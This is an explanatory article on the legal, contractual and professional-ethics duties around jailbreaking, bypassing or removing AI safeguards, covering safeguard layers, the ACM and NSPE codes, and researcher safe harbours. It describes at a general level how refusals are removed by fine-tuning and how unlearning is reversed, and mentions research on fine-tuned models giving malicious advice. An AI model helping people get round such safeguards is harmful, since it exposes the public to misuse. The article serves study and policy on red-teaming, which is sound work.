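# Professional duties not to disable or bypass AI safeguards: jailbreak research, safeguard removal and the law

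## What counts as a safeguard, and what can bind a professional not to remove it

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI model will do or who may use it. Companies that build large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, which produce text and code in answer to requests) fit them with safeguards against uses such as weapons development, computer intrusion and fraud. People who work with these models sometimes bypass or remove the safeguards, for different reasons. A security researcher may want to find a weakness before a criminal does, a toxicologist may want an answer that the safeguards block, a seller may want to charge for forbidden output, and an engineer may be following a manager's instruction. Whether any of them breaches a duty depends on whose safeguard it was and on which statutes, contracts, codes of conduct and research customs apply.

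Some definitions of "safeguard" are broader than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) includes any protective measure meant to keep an AI system from doing harm. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes only technical measures that the leading developers put in place to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. This narrower definition leaves out the instructions and checks that a business customer adds when it builds a product on someone else's model. The broader definition is more useful here because a professional can have duties about those too.

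### The layers on a deployed model

A commercial chatbot usually has several safeguards because its makers expect each one to fail some of the time, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, illustrate it with stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a request that gets through a hole in one slice should be stopped by the next.

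The innermost layer is the trained refusal. After its first and largest round of training, a model has broad abilities but no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, including refusals, and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Some have another AI model do part of the rating against written principles. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, current methods of this kind change a model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying abilities intact. Getting past a refusal can matter so much because the model still has the knowledge behind it.

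The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, separate from the model itself, that the operator of an application, such as an airline or a tutoring company, writes for the model to receive before any user input. These instructions can limit the subjects the model will discuss or the people it will serve. Revealing them does not in itself disable them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its own system prompts and does not class techniques for extracting them from Claude as a cybersecurity risk.

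Filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that inspect the requests sent to a model or the answers it gives. Anthropic's classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, two grades of "dual use", and benign uses. Penetration testing, in which a client has specialists attack its own systems, falls in the high-risk dual-use group, and Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it can trust. The company also sets a "safety margin", so the filter blocks some requests that Anthropic itself considers harmless. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the work was improper, and a professional may be unable to use the model for a lawful job.

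Account checks determine which users get which capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reserved the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ordinary paying customers were to get access to the model within days.

Monitoring catches what the other layers miss, often after the fact. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside Astra's trained refusals and classifiers. The response depends on how serious the problem is. The Frontier Model Forum describes blocking answers, closing sessions, human review and, in severe cases, reporting to law enforcement.

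Different parties control these layers, and control shifts sharply once a developer lets people download the model.

| Layer | Model that its developer hosts | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer, though some sell customers a fine-tuning service | Whoever holds the copy |
| System prompt | Usually the operator of the application, within the developer's terms | Whoever runs the copy |
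| Input and output filters | The developer; an operator may add its own | Whoever runs the copy, if they install any |
| Account checks | The developer for its customers, the operator for its users | Whoever runs the copy, for any users they admit |
| Monitoring | The developer, the operator or a cloud host | Whoever runs the copy; the original developer has no view of it |

Meta's open-weight Llama 4 is an example of the right-hand column. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the model, lists Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield as protections that Meta mentions in its distribution materials. These tools are separate from the model, so a company that runs Llama 4 without them is declining to install safeguards rather than removing them. Whether it owed anyone a duty to install them is a separate question.

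Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outside tester of a closed model can rarely tell whether a filter caught the request, the model itself declined, or the interface cut the answer short. A tester who gets past a safeguard may therefore not know whose it was.

### Bypassing, removing, weakening

These acts can all produce the same prohibited text, but they differ in their lasting effects and in who had the right to do them.

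A bypass, or jailbreak, leaves the safeguard in place. The user gets the model to act against it in a particular exchange, but it still applies to other users, and the developer may notice the gap and fix it. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. That rate had been falling, and newer models may well resist attacks better.

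Removal changes the model or its configuration, so that the safeguard no longer operates for anyone who uses that copy. A common method is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Plenty of fine-tuning has nothing to do with safeguards; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as ordinary uses. But models learn to refuse largely through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can undo that. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. Someone who alters a model can therefore remove more than she meant to, which matters wherever a duty depends on intent.

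A system's own operator weakens a safeguard by turning it down, for instance by loosening a filter or shortening a list of banned subjects. Developers do this routinely. Meta's *The Llama 4 Herd* lists a lower overall refusal rate among Llama 4's changes, and Anthropic describes its safety margin as adjustable, though for Fable 5 it made the margin larger. Excessive refusal is a fault in a product, and correcting it is ordinary engineering. But the operator may have promised a supplier or a regulator that the safeguard would stay, and the people it protected may never learn that it has gone. Weakening differs from removal in authority more than in technique. An employee in charge of a system prompt is doing maintenance when they edit it, while a colleague without that authority who makes the same edit may be committing sabotage.

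Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without that screening, and the developer cannot recall the weights or make users patch their copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

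Researchers have tried to build open models that resist tampering, with mixed results. "Unlearning", which trains dangerous knowledge out of a finished model, has proved fragile. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Keeping harmful material out of the original training data holds up better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Outsiders have little information about how well a given model resists tampering, because developers generally don't report on it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found when it compared their published documentation.

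Altering an open model is not suspect in itself. Openness lets researchers without large budgets examine a model closely and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible when somebody modifies such a model to do harm.

Red-teaming, the deliberate attack on a system to find weaknesses so that someone can fix or disclose them, involves bypassing safeguards almost by definition. Developers depend on it because they need concrete examples of failure before they can train a model to avoid them. In traditional security, a red team is authorised to play the adversary. Longpre and colleagues use the term more broadly for AI, to include outsiders who test a released system with or without the company's explicit consent, so calling a test red-teaming does not establish whether the tester had permission.

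For good faith, Longpre and colleagues borrow the definition that the United States Department of Justice wrote in 2022 for security research. The researcher must access a system solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what she learns mainly to promote security or safety. They extend the definition to cover research into any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally disallows.

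### Where a duty can come from

Bypassing a safeguard is a breach of duty only if law, a contract, a professional code or research ethics forbids it. Each of these has its own enforcers, and the penalties vary widely.

The law binds everyone within its jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it. Prosecutors and regulators enforce it, and companies and individuals who claim an injury can bring civil cases. Sanctions include damages, court orders, fines and prison. In the United States, the main laws that might apply to bypassing or removing AI safeguards are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of copyright law, which covers breaking technical locks. Both predate language models by decades.

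Most people are first bound by contract. Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, including a usage policy that generally prohibits much more than the law does. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaching the policy breaches the terms, and that the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. Losing an account can stop a researcher's work altogether if their other projects run on the same model. By March 2024, companies had already suspended good-faith researchers without warning or a chance to appeal.

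Other contracts matter too. Open-weight models come with licences, and some, such as Meta's for Llama, are restrictive. A business that builds a product on a hosted model has usually accepted the developer's conditions on how that product may behave. An employment contract, usually enforced by dismissal, can oblige an engineer to leave safeguards in place, but it can also put her under a manager who wants one removed.

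Professional codes come from membership bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE, an engineers' association. These bodies can discipline their members, up to expulsion. They can't discipline an engineer who never joined, though her employment contract may require her to follow the code.

University ethics committees, funders, journals and conferences enforce research ethics, and can withhold approval, money or publication. Ethics committees exist mainly to protect human participants, so they may never review a test that involves one researcher and one model. Custom doesn't give very clear guidance either. Longpre and colleagues found that impressions varied widely on whether to notify a company before publishing and whether to release prompts at all. Their evidence is limited but first-hand, since it came from informal discussion among themselves and their colleagues.

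"Professional violation" is a loose term when applied to AI engineers. It might mean a crime, a broken contract, a breach of a code that the person may never have agreed to follow, or merely conduct that colleagues deplore, so anyone who uses it should say which. A regulator can stop a doctor or solicitor who commits a professional violation from practising, but most AI engineers hold no licence and can keep training models even if a professional association expels them. Licensed people who use AI in their work are a partial exception, since a doctor who bypasses a medical chatbot's safeguards still answers to the medical regulator for what happens to the patient.

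### Five questions for every case

The answers to five questions separate most of the cases from one another.

1. Whose safeguard was it? An operator may rewrite its own system prompt and have no right at all to defeat the developer's filter. With a downloaded model, the person who holds the copy controls every layer, and any duty has to come from the licence, the law or a promise to someone else.

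2. Who gave permission? Anthropic observes that legitimate security testing and a real attack can involve the same actions, and that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The permission has to come from the right party. A company that invites a tester to attack its own chatbot cannot speak for the developer of the model underneath.

3. What was the purpose? Purpose is hard to observe and easy to claim, so conduct has to stand in for it: whether the person reported the flaw, kept the testing within bounds, or sold the result.

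4. What was released? It may be a single answer, a description of the technique or an altered model that strangers can download. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks grades how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can put it to use and how easily they can find it. One illustration is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have rated as serious; now that every scanner detects it, the same output would rate zero. The Frontier Model Forum has released version 1.0 of a common scale with four similar factors, as Kumari reported in *Explained* on 9 November 2026, and is taking comments until 21 December. Both scales deal with cybersecurity only.

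5. Who bore the risk? A tester who breaks a model in a closed trial, from her own account, mostly puts her own access and standing at stake. Someone who sells bypassed access, or publishes a model without its refusals, passes the risk to people who never agreed to carry it and who have no contract under which to complain.

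## What the professional codes of conduct say

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed US engineers, both publish codes of ethics that could apply to someone who bypasses an AI safeguard. Neither code mentions jailbreaks or safeguard removal. ACM adopted its code in June 2018 (ACM, 2018), more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and NSPE last revised its code in July 2019, according to its published history (NSPE, 2026). Any argument that a jailbreak breaches either code must therefore rely on general rules about harm, access, honesty and loyalty to clients, and it is strong for some conduct but rather weak for the rest.

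Other professional bodies have begun to update their codes. The British Engineering Council revised its Statement of Ethical Principles in 2026 to reflect changes in technology and practice (IGEM, *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles*, 2026). The statement's five principles underpin the codes of the institutions the council licenses. The Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April, citing the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026). The Australian Computer Society is reviewing its code (ACS, *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*).

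Members of the IEEE pledge to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. This pledge supports reporting a dangerous bypass but does not specify how to report it. Security researchers also use the Menlo Report, which the United States Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Beneficence means weighing probable benefits against probable harms, including harms to people who never agreed to take part in a study.

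### Harm, evaluation and security in the ACM code

ACM addresses its code to anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", though only its members commit to it. The code puts the public good first throughout. ACM also warns that several principles may apply to one act, and that professionals have to weigh them rather than follow the code like an algorithm.

Principle 1.2 is to avoid harm, which ACM defines as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. By that definition, getting past a refusal is not harmful in itself, for example when a user tricks a model into swearing. Extracting a working attack on a hospital's computers and passing it on clearly does cause harm, or soon will. People must undo or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally as far as they can, and must be able to justify any they cause deliberately. The principle also includes a duty to report signs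 of risk in a system, with a caution that careless reports can do damage too.

Principle 2.5 requires thorough evaluation of computer systems and "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it often or not deploy it. The principle supports red-teaming, because it makes looking for weaknesses part of competent work. An engineer who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing, then ships it relying on the original developer's safety tests, violates the principle because those tests were run on a different model. Under ACM's older *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, engineers should similarly approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe.

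Under ACM's principle 2.9, people who build systems must protect them against intentional misuse and plan for monitoring, patching and vulnerability reports. An operator who removes a filter to save money would struggle to reconcile that with 2.9. But ACM also wants professionals to discourage security precautions that inhibit legitimate use, so an operator who loosens an over-cautious filter after checking the effects can cite the same principle. Principle 3.6 adds that leaders should take care when they change features people still depend on. ACM evidently had ageing software in mind, but the wording also fits a filter that protects children.

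### When a jailbreak counts as unauthorised access

Principle 2.8 is the most relevant. A professional should not access another party's computer system, software or data without a reasonable belief that the access would be authorised, or "a compelling belief that it is consistent with the public good". Public access to a system does not by itself imply authorisation. Some AI companies promise not to penalise testers who follow set conditions, and such a promise would provide the authorisation.

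It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as unauthorised "access". A paying customer already has permission to use the model, so a jailbreak arguably gives her no new access and only gets a different answer from the same system. The developer could reply that it authorised some uses but not others, and that a refusal marks the boundary.

ACM took something like the developer's view in its fictional *Case Study* on malicious inputs. The case concerns Blocker Plus, a web filter that helps American schools and libraries comply with a child-protection law. Its makers used feedback from users to train the filter, and activist groups exploited this until it blocked material on gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination and climate change. Although the system was open to the public, ACM found that the groups had breached 2.8, since they had no reason to think that the makers would authorise malicious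 input. It also faulted the makers, under 2.5 and 2.9, for failing to guard against misuse. On this reasoning, both the people who defeat a weak safeguard and the people who built it are at fault.

The activists corrupted the filter for every school and library that relied on it, which is closer to removing a safeguard than to bypassing one with a jailbreak. ACM's example does not cover a user who gets one forbidden answer for herself and leaves the safeguard intact for everyone else. It therefore gives fairly firm support for a duty not to tamper with shared safeguards, but only suggestive support for a duty not to jailbreak privately. ACM also does not regard every removal of a safeguard as misconduct. It notes, without objection, that the law behind Blocker Plus requires libraries to disable the filter on request, to reduce its effect on adults.

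### The public-good exception

The exception in 2.8 could excuse a great deal if read generously. ACM's heading allows access "when compelled by the public good", but the guidance underneath requires only a compelling belief that the access is *consistent* with the public good. A researcher who probes a chatbot without permission because she thinks the public ought to know how safe it is might satisfy the guidance but not the heading.

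A second fictional example favours the stricter reading. ACM describes Rogue Services, a web host that sheltered spam and malware, refused repeated requests to intervene and operated from a country whose laws did not stop it. A team of security companies and government organisations wrote a worm (a program that spreads by itself) to destroy the malicious services. ACM accepted that the worm would enter Rogue's systems without authorisation and destroy data there. It still thought the exception applied, provided that the worm's creators confined it to Rogue's systems and took precautions for Rogue's honest customers. ACM concluded that such methods should be used only when other approaches have failed. It modelled the case on a real incident that did not require a worm. In November 2008 the company that connected the web host McColo to the internet cut it off, which disrupted several of the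 world's largest networks of hijacked computers.

Few jailbreaks would pass that test, because the developer of a hosted model is usually a lawful business to which the tester can report a problem first. The exception looks stronger where a company uses its restrictions to avoid scrutiny. ACM recognises a right to restrict access only if the restrictions are consistent with the rest of the code, and a ban on testing a model for racial discrimination, for example, is hard to reconcile with the principle on fairness.

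*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney, Schneier and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about facial recognition. It says that attacks on machine-learning systems can serve socially desirable ends, and that defences against those attacks can help to suppress dissent and limit investigation. Its concern is partly for people who are subject to a system, and who have more at stake than a chatbot's customer. The exception therefore has a plausible use in AI testing, but offering it to everyone who disagrees with a refusal would be a stretch.

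### Public safety and loyalty in the NSPE code

The engineers' code has no equivalent of 2.8. Its first canon requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. They must also act as faithful agents or trustees for employers and clients, avoid deceptive acts, behave lawfully, protect confidential information and recognise the proprietary interests of others.

A jailbreak can breach these rules only indirectly, by endangering the public, breaking a law, involving deceit or infringing somebody's rights. A rule against deceptive acts probably does not cover the false stories that many jailbreaks depend on, because the engineer tells them to a program. Lying to the company's staff to pass an account check is a much clearer case of deceit.

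### One engineer, one bypass, four choices

Suppose a licensed engineer who belongs to both bodies is writing a chemical-safety report for a client. While using a hosted model through an ordinary account, she finds a way of asking that gets it to answer questions its safeguards should block. Because she found it by accident, the discovery breaches neither code. She might report the bypass to the developer, post it in full, sell it, or use it to finish the report. Neither code contains a ruling on these facts, so the verdicts here come from their general rules.

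| Her choice | ACM code | NSPE code |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | Required if the risk is serious (1.2, 2.5) | Supported by the duty to the public; no rule plainly requires it |
| Post it in full | Depends on the likely harm and what she tried first (1.2, 2.7) | Depends on the danger to the public; accuracy is not enough |
| Sell it | Breach if misuse is a likely result (1.2) | Breach if she believes the buyer's business is dishonest |
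| Use it for the client | Probable breach, usually a minor one (1.3, 1.5, 2.8) | Unsettled; turns on the law, candour and care with the client's data |

Reporting is the easy case. Principle 2.5 of the ACM code requires her to tell the "appropriate parties" about any issue that might result in major risk, and the developer is the obvious one. One NSPE rule requires engineers to notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when their judgment is overruled and life or property is in danger. Another requires them to report violations of the code itself. Neither rule covers a flaw in a stranger's product, so her duty under the NSPE code would have to rest on its general canon about public safety. Both codes also protect confidential information. If her conversation with the model contains the client's data, she should remove the data or get the client's consent before sending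 the developer a record.

Posting a bypass in full brings two parts of the ACM code into conflict. Principle 2.7 encourages professionals to share technical knowledge with the public, including knowledge of vulnerabilities. Principle 1.2 requires them to minimise harm and to follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. In conventional software security, best practice usually means telling the developer first and allowing time for a fix. The argument from best practice is weaker for AI, because Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether to notify the company at all and whether to release prompts. The ACM code also doesn't set a waiting period.

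Much then depends on what the bypass lets people obtain. If it yields dangerous instructions, posting a working method before anyone has had the chance to fix the flaw is very hard to defend. She has a better case if she reported it and the company did nothing, because ACM accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary when leaders fail to curb a risk. Even then, a description without the exact wording might be enough to warn people. NSPE likewise encourages engineers to extend public knowledge of engineering. But in an opinion on criticism posted to social media, its ethics board observed that although truth is an absolute defence to defamation, professional ethics requires more. By the same reasoning, showing that the bypass works isn't enough to defend the post.

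Neither code has a rule against selling a vulnerability, and whether a sale breaches them depends mostly on the buyer. If the developer pays her a reward for the report, the sale has the same effect as reporting it. If she sells to people who want forbidden output to commit fraud, she clearly breaches more general rules in both codes. The ACM code requires an ethical justification for intentional harm, and profit isn't one. The NSPE code forbids engineers to associate in business with anyone they believe is engaged in a fraudulent or dishonest enterprise.

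The case is harder when a broker won't name his customers. NSPE's rule depends on what the engineer believes, so she could say that she didn't ask who they were. That excuse doesn't work under the ACM code, where avoiding harm begins with careful thought about everyone a decision might affect.

The codes give least help with the choice to use the bypass for the client, which is probably the choice working professionals face most often. Her purpose is lawful and the client needs the answer. The safeguard may also have blocked her request wrongly, since Anthropic, for one, deliberately sets its filters to catch some harmless requests. Principle 2.9 would support a complaint to the developer, but it doesn't authorise her to use the bypass. After a refusal, it is hard for her to claim she reasonably believed the developer would permit the request, and a client's deadline is hardly a compelling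 public good.

A professional who jailbreaks another company's AI model, against its usage policy, probably breaches the ACM code. Principle 1.3 requires professionals to honour commitments and 1.5 requires them to respect licence agreements, and she accepted the company's terms when she opened her account. Principle 2.3, on respecting rules, doesn't apply to the usage policy because it covers laws and the policies of organisations to which the professional belongs. The breach is minor if the model's answer was harmless and she kept the method to herself.

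The nearest NSPE ruling, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns ordinary use of AI. An engineer gave a client's information to one AI program to draft a report and used another to draw up plans for groundwater works. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board found that uploading the client's information without permission amounted to putting it in the public domain, and that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the plans after only a cursory review. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

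Under the ruling, she must keep the client's data out of the model when preparing the chemical-safety report, unless the client agrees, and check the model's answer as closely as she would check an intern's work. It is less certain whether she must mention the bypass, because the board was lenient about a tool that the engineer in its case was free to use. A client might well want to know that a report relied on a breach of a supplier's terms, and a faithful agent would probably disclose it.

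The two codes differ here in emphasis. Under NSPE's code, the engineer owes the client special loyalty, but public safety comes first. ACM asks her to consider all stakeholders, including the developer and anyone the bypass might eventually hurt. She can avoid the conflict by asking the developer for wider access, using another source, or telling the client that the model won't answer.

### Who enforces the codes

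ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics interprets the code and judges complaints. Under the procedure in force in August 2022, a complaint had to concern a member and normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. Contested cases went to ACM's governing Council or, if both sides agreed, to a panel of three Council members. The Council had to find it more likely than not that a violation had occurred, and three-quarters of all its members had to vote for any finding or sanction. Appeals now go to a separate committee, which expects new material and sets a 30-day limit.

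ACM can impose sanctions ranging from a letter of admonishment, through conference bans, publication bans and suspension, to expulsion. For an academic who studies jailbreaks, a ban on publishing with ACM could do more damage than losing membership. Under its procedure, ACM could decline or postpone a complaint already the subject of legal action or a government investigation, so in the most serious cases a court would probably rule first.

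ACM keeps its ethics proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, though it may announce the result to members. According to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, some people argue that ACM should disclose more about the violations it finds. An item in the magazine mentions a case in which repeated ethical violations led to loss of membership and a ban, but nothing connects the case with AI safeguards. Neither ACM nor NSPE appears to have published a sanction for bypassing an AI safeguard. In ACM's case, this is only weak evidence that it has never imposed one, since it could have done so without telling the public.

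NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, by contrast, issues opinions that interpret the code, usually based on hypothetical facts. NSPE reports that the board has seven licensed members and has issued more than 650 opinions since 1954. State licensing boards discipline licensed engineers under their own rules of conduct. NCEES (2019), the national council to which those boards belong, describes enforcement as one of their two main functions, alongside licensing.

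A state board can stop a licensed engineer from practising, which ACM cannot do, but few AI engineers hold a licence. The recorded cases also concern matters other than AI safeguards. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, a review by a company that sells courses to engineers, covers ten years of discipline in New York to 2025 and describes violations including missed training requirements, fraudulent filings, conflicts of interest and criminal convictions. A licensed engineer convicted over a jailbreak might also come before the board, but the case would then depend mainly on the criminal law.

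Security testers have more to lose. ISC2 and CREST certify people and companies in the field, and some clients insist on certification, so a tester who loses it can lose work. Academic conferences can also enforce ethical standards, as when reviewers for the USENIX Security Symposium reject a paper on ethical grounds, which they can do even if its authors belong to no professional body.

### Licences for AI engineers

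In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes replacing voluntary codes with binding duties. She attributes harmful AI to engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. She doubts that government has the expertise and speed to solve the problem alone, and notes that plaintiffs have had little success suing technology companies.

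Sharma's remedy is to make AI engineering a profession in the legal sense. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, which would require some standardised training and proof of competence. They would then have to follow mandatory technical and ethical standards developed by the profession for different fields of use. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care would face a malpractice claim and could lose the right to practise. Sharma also wants engineers to owe a duty to third parties, so that people harmed by a product could sue even if they weren't customers.

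Sharma opens with the rush of medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies and researchers produced hundreds of tools within months, some built, tested and deployed within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 systems for detecting the disease or predicting its course from chest images and found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals had already used such tools on patients. Sharma argues that engineers would have hesitated to sell them if they could have faced malpractice claims.

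The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* lists three marks of a profession: advanced expertise, self-regulation and service to a public good. AI engineers have the expertise, and many say they serve a public good, but they lack a body that controls entry and can remove people. Sharma's plan would create one. It covers people who build commercial products, so it would apply to an engineer who removes a filter before launch, and might give her professional grounds to refuse if a manager ordered it. It would not apply to an outsider who jailbreaks the finished product or an anonymous seller of bypassed access, because neither builds anything that requires a licence.

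Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has explored malpractice liability for software engineers without calling for licensing. Sharma reports that he is sceptical of a professional standard of care for AI engineers because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. She replies that AI engineering should professionalise for this very reason, because licensing would force the discipline to mature.

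On safeguards, Choi's objection is the stronger argument for now. A court in a malpractice case has to compare what the engineer did with what competent colleagues would have done, and competent colleagues still disagree about when to disclose a jailbreak. The industry's common scale for rating jailbreaks covers only cybersecurity and is still open for comment. Sharma may be right that a licensing body would produce standards sooner, but until it did, engineers would risk their careers under rules that nobody could state in advance.

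Licensing can also protect incumbents, a danger Sharma discusses as professional protectionism. NSPE's code, for example, once banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners on safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that antitrust law does not let a professional association restrict competition on the theory that competition itself harms the public. In 1993 NSPE settled federal charges that it had restricted truthful advertising. Neither episode rules out binding safety standards, and the Court left room for lawful ones and for regulation. But they show that a profession can present a rule that benefits its members as one that protects the public. A licensing body for AI engineers could do the same, for example by classing independent testing as unlicensed practice.

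NSPE now takes a position close to Sharma's but narrower. It wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. This would cover some operators whom a licence for builders might miss, but it would leave out most makers of general chatbots unless regulators decided that chatbots directly affect public safety. NSPE represents licensed engineers and has an interest in extending licensing, so its proposal should be examined carefully, though not dismissed for that reason.

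## Permission to test: terms of service, safe harbours and their limits

An outsider needs an AI company's permission to bypass its safeguards without breaching its terms. Permission also matters for professional ethics, because ACM's rule on access depends partly on whether the tester reasonably believed that the system's owner would authorise it. Some companies publish conditions that any tester can meet, some vet applicants one at a time, and Anthropic does both.

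### What the terms forbid and what a breach costs

A developer's usage policy can prohibit safety research without mentioning research. A tester who wants to know whether a model will write an extortion letter has to ask for one, which breaks the policy.

In July 2023, many prominent AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. In 2024, eight of the researchers behind the safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues reported for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' vulnerabilities. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that researchers still could not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini within the rules, even to assess threats to American national security.

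The developers' policies differed in 2024. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed their findings appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. After an early draft of the safe-harbour proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Meta and Anthropic protected security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

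A company's quickest penalty for a breach of its terms is to close the account, which it can do without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes an implicit threat to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A lawsuit is slower and often not worthwhile, because a company that sues for breach of contract normally has to prove a loss to recover more than a token sum, and a private test rarely causes it much loss.

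Terms of service can affect what people study even if a company never enforces them. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what others get away with and then copy them. Some may choose milder subjects, such as text rather than images, or share findings only with close contacts. Someone planning a fraud doesn't have the same reason to hold back, so the terms may deter people who would report a weakness more than those who would exploit it.

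Developers have since permitted some outside testing. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. It does this through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite the public to report flaws. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities.

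A tester still has to use the right programme. Anthropic has a separate bounty for flaws in its code and infrastructure, and the May 2026 version of that policy put jailbreaks out of scope and gave a different address for reporting them. Anthropic promised not to sue over research that followed the policy, so the promise probably does not protect someone who jailbreaks Claude. It also requires testers to do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, keep no data, obey all applicable laws, and not demand payment in return for disclosure. It excludes anyone living in a country under United States sanctions. Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, the same wording that the researchers had criticised two years earlier.

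### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed that AI developers voluntarily commit to two safe harbours for good-faith research. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people over such research, whether under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Section 1201 or its own terms. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts or throttle their access. Both would cover research into any flaw, including every kind of output that the company's terms prohibit.

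The proposal covers account loss as well as lawsuits because a promise not to sue does not help a researcher who has lost access. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, follow the company's disclosure policy, protect users' privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

Criminals could not gain the protection of the legal safe harbour just by declaring in advance that they were doing research. Anyone who relies on it must be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, and a person who sold the output or never reported the flaw could not do so.

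The technical half of the safe harbour is harder, because a company has to decide about an account while the testing is going on, and a researcher's requests for dangerous material can look just like an attacker's in its monitoring. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and proposes two solutions. Companies could let trusted universities or non-profit organisations approve research accounts, or they could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

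Outside approval would also reduce favouritism. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. Even if that impression is wrong, a company that chooses its own examiners has a clear conflict of interest. But universities would have favourites too, and a capable tester without an institution might be no better off.

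More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. According to ARVA, an alliance concerned with AI risks and vulnerabilities, the letter's demands include basic protections and fairer access. The researchers who made the proposal had reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. A Stanford HAI brief repeated the finding in February 2025, but six of the same researchers wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

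The legal safe harbour would protect researchers mainly from civil claims. A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges or other companies from suing. Its permission may still indirectly help a defendant accused of *unauthorised* access. GitHub uses this approach for conventional security research. It promises not to report good-faith violations of its bounty policy to the police and declares that research consistent with the policy is "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains Section 1201.

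### HackerOne's standard promise

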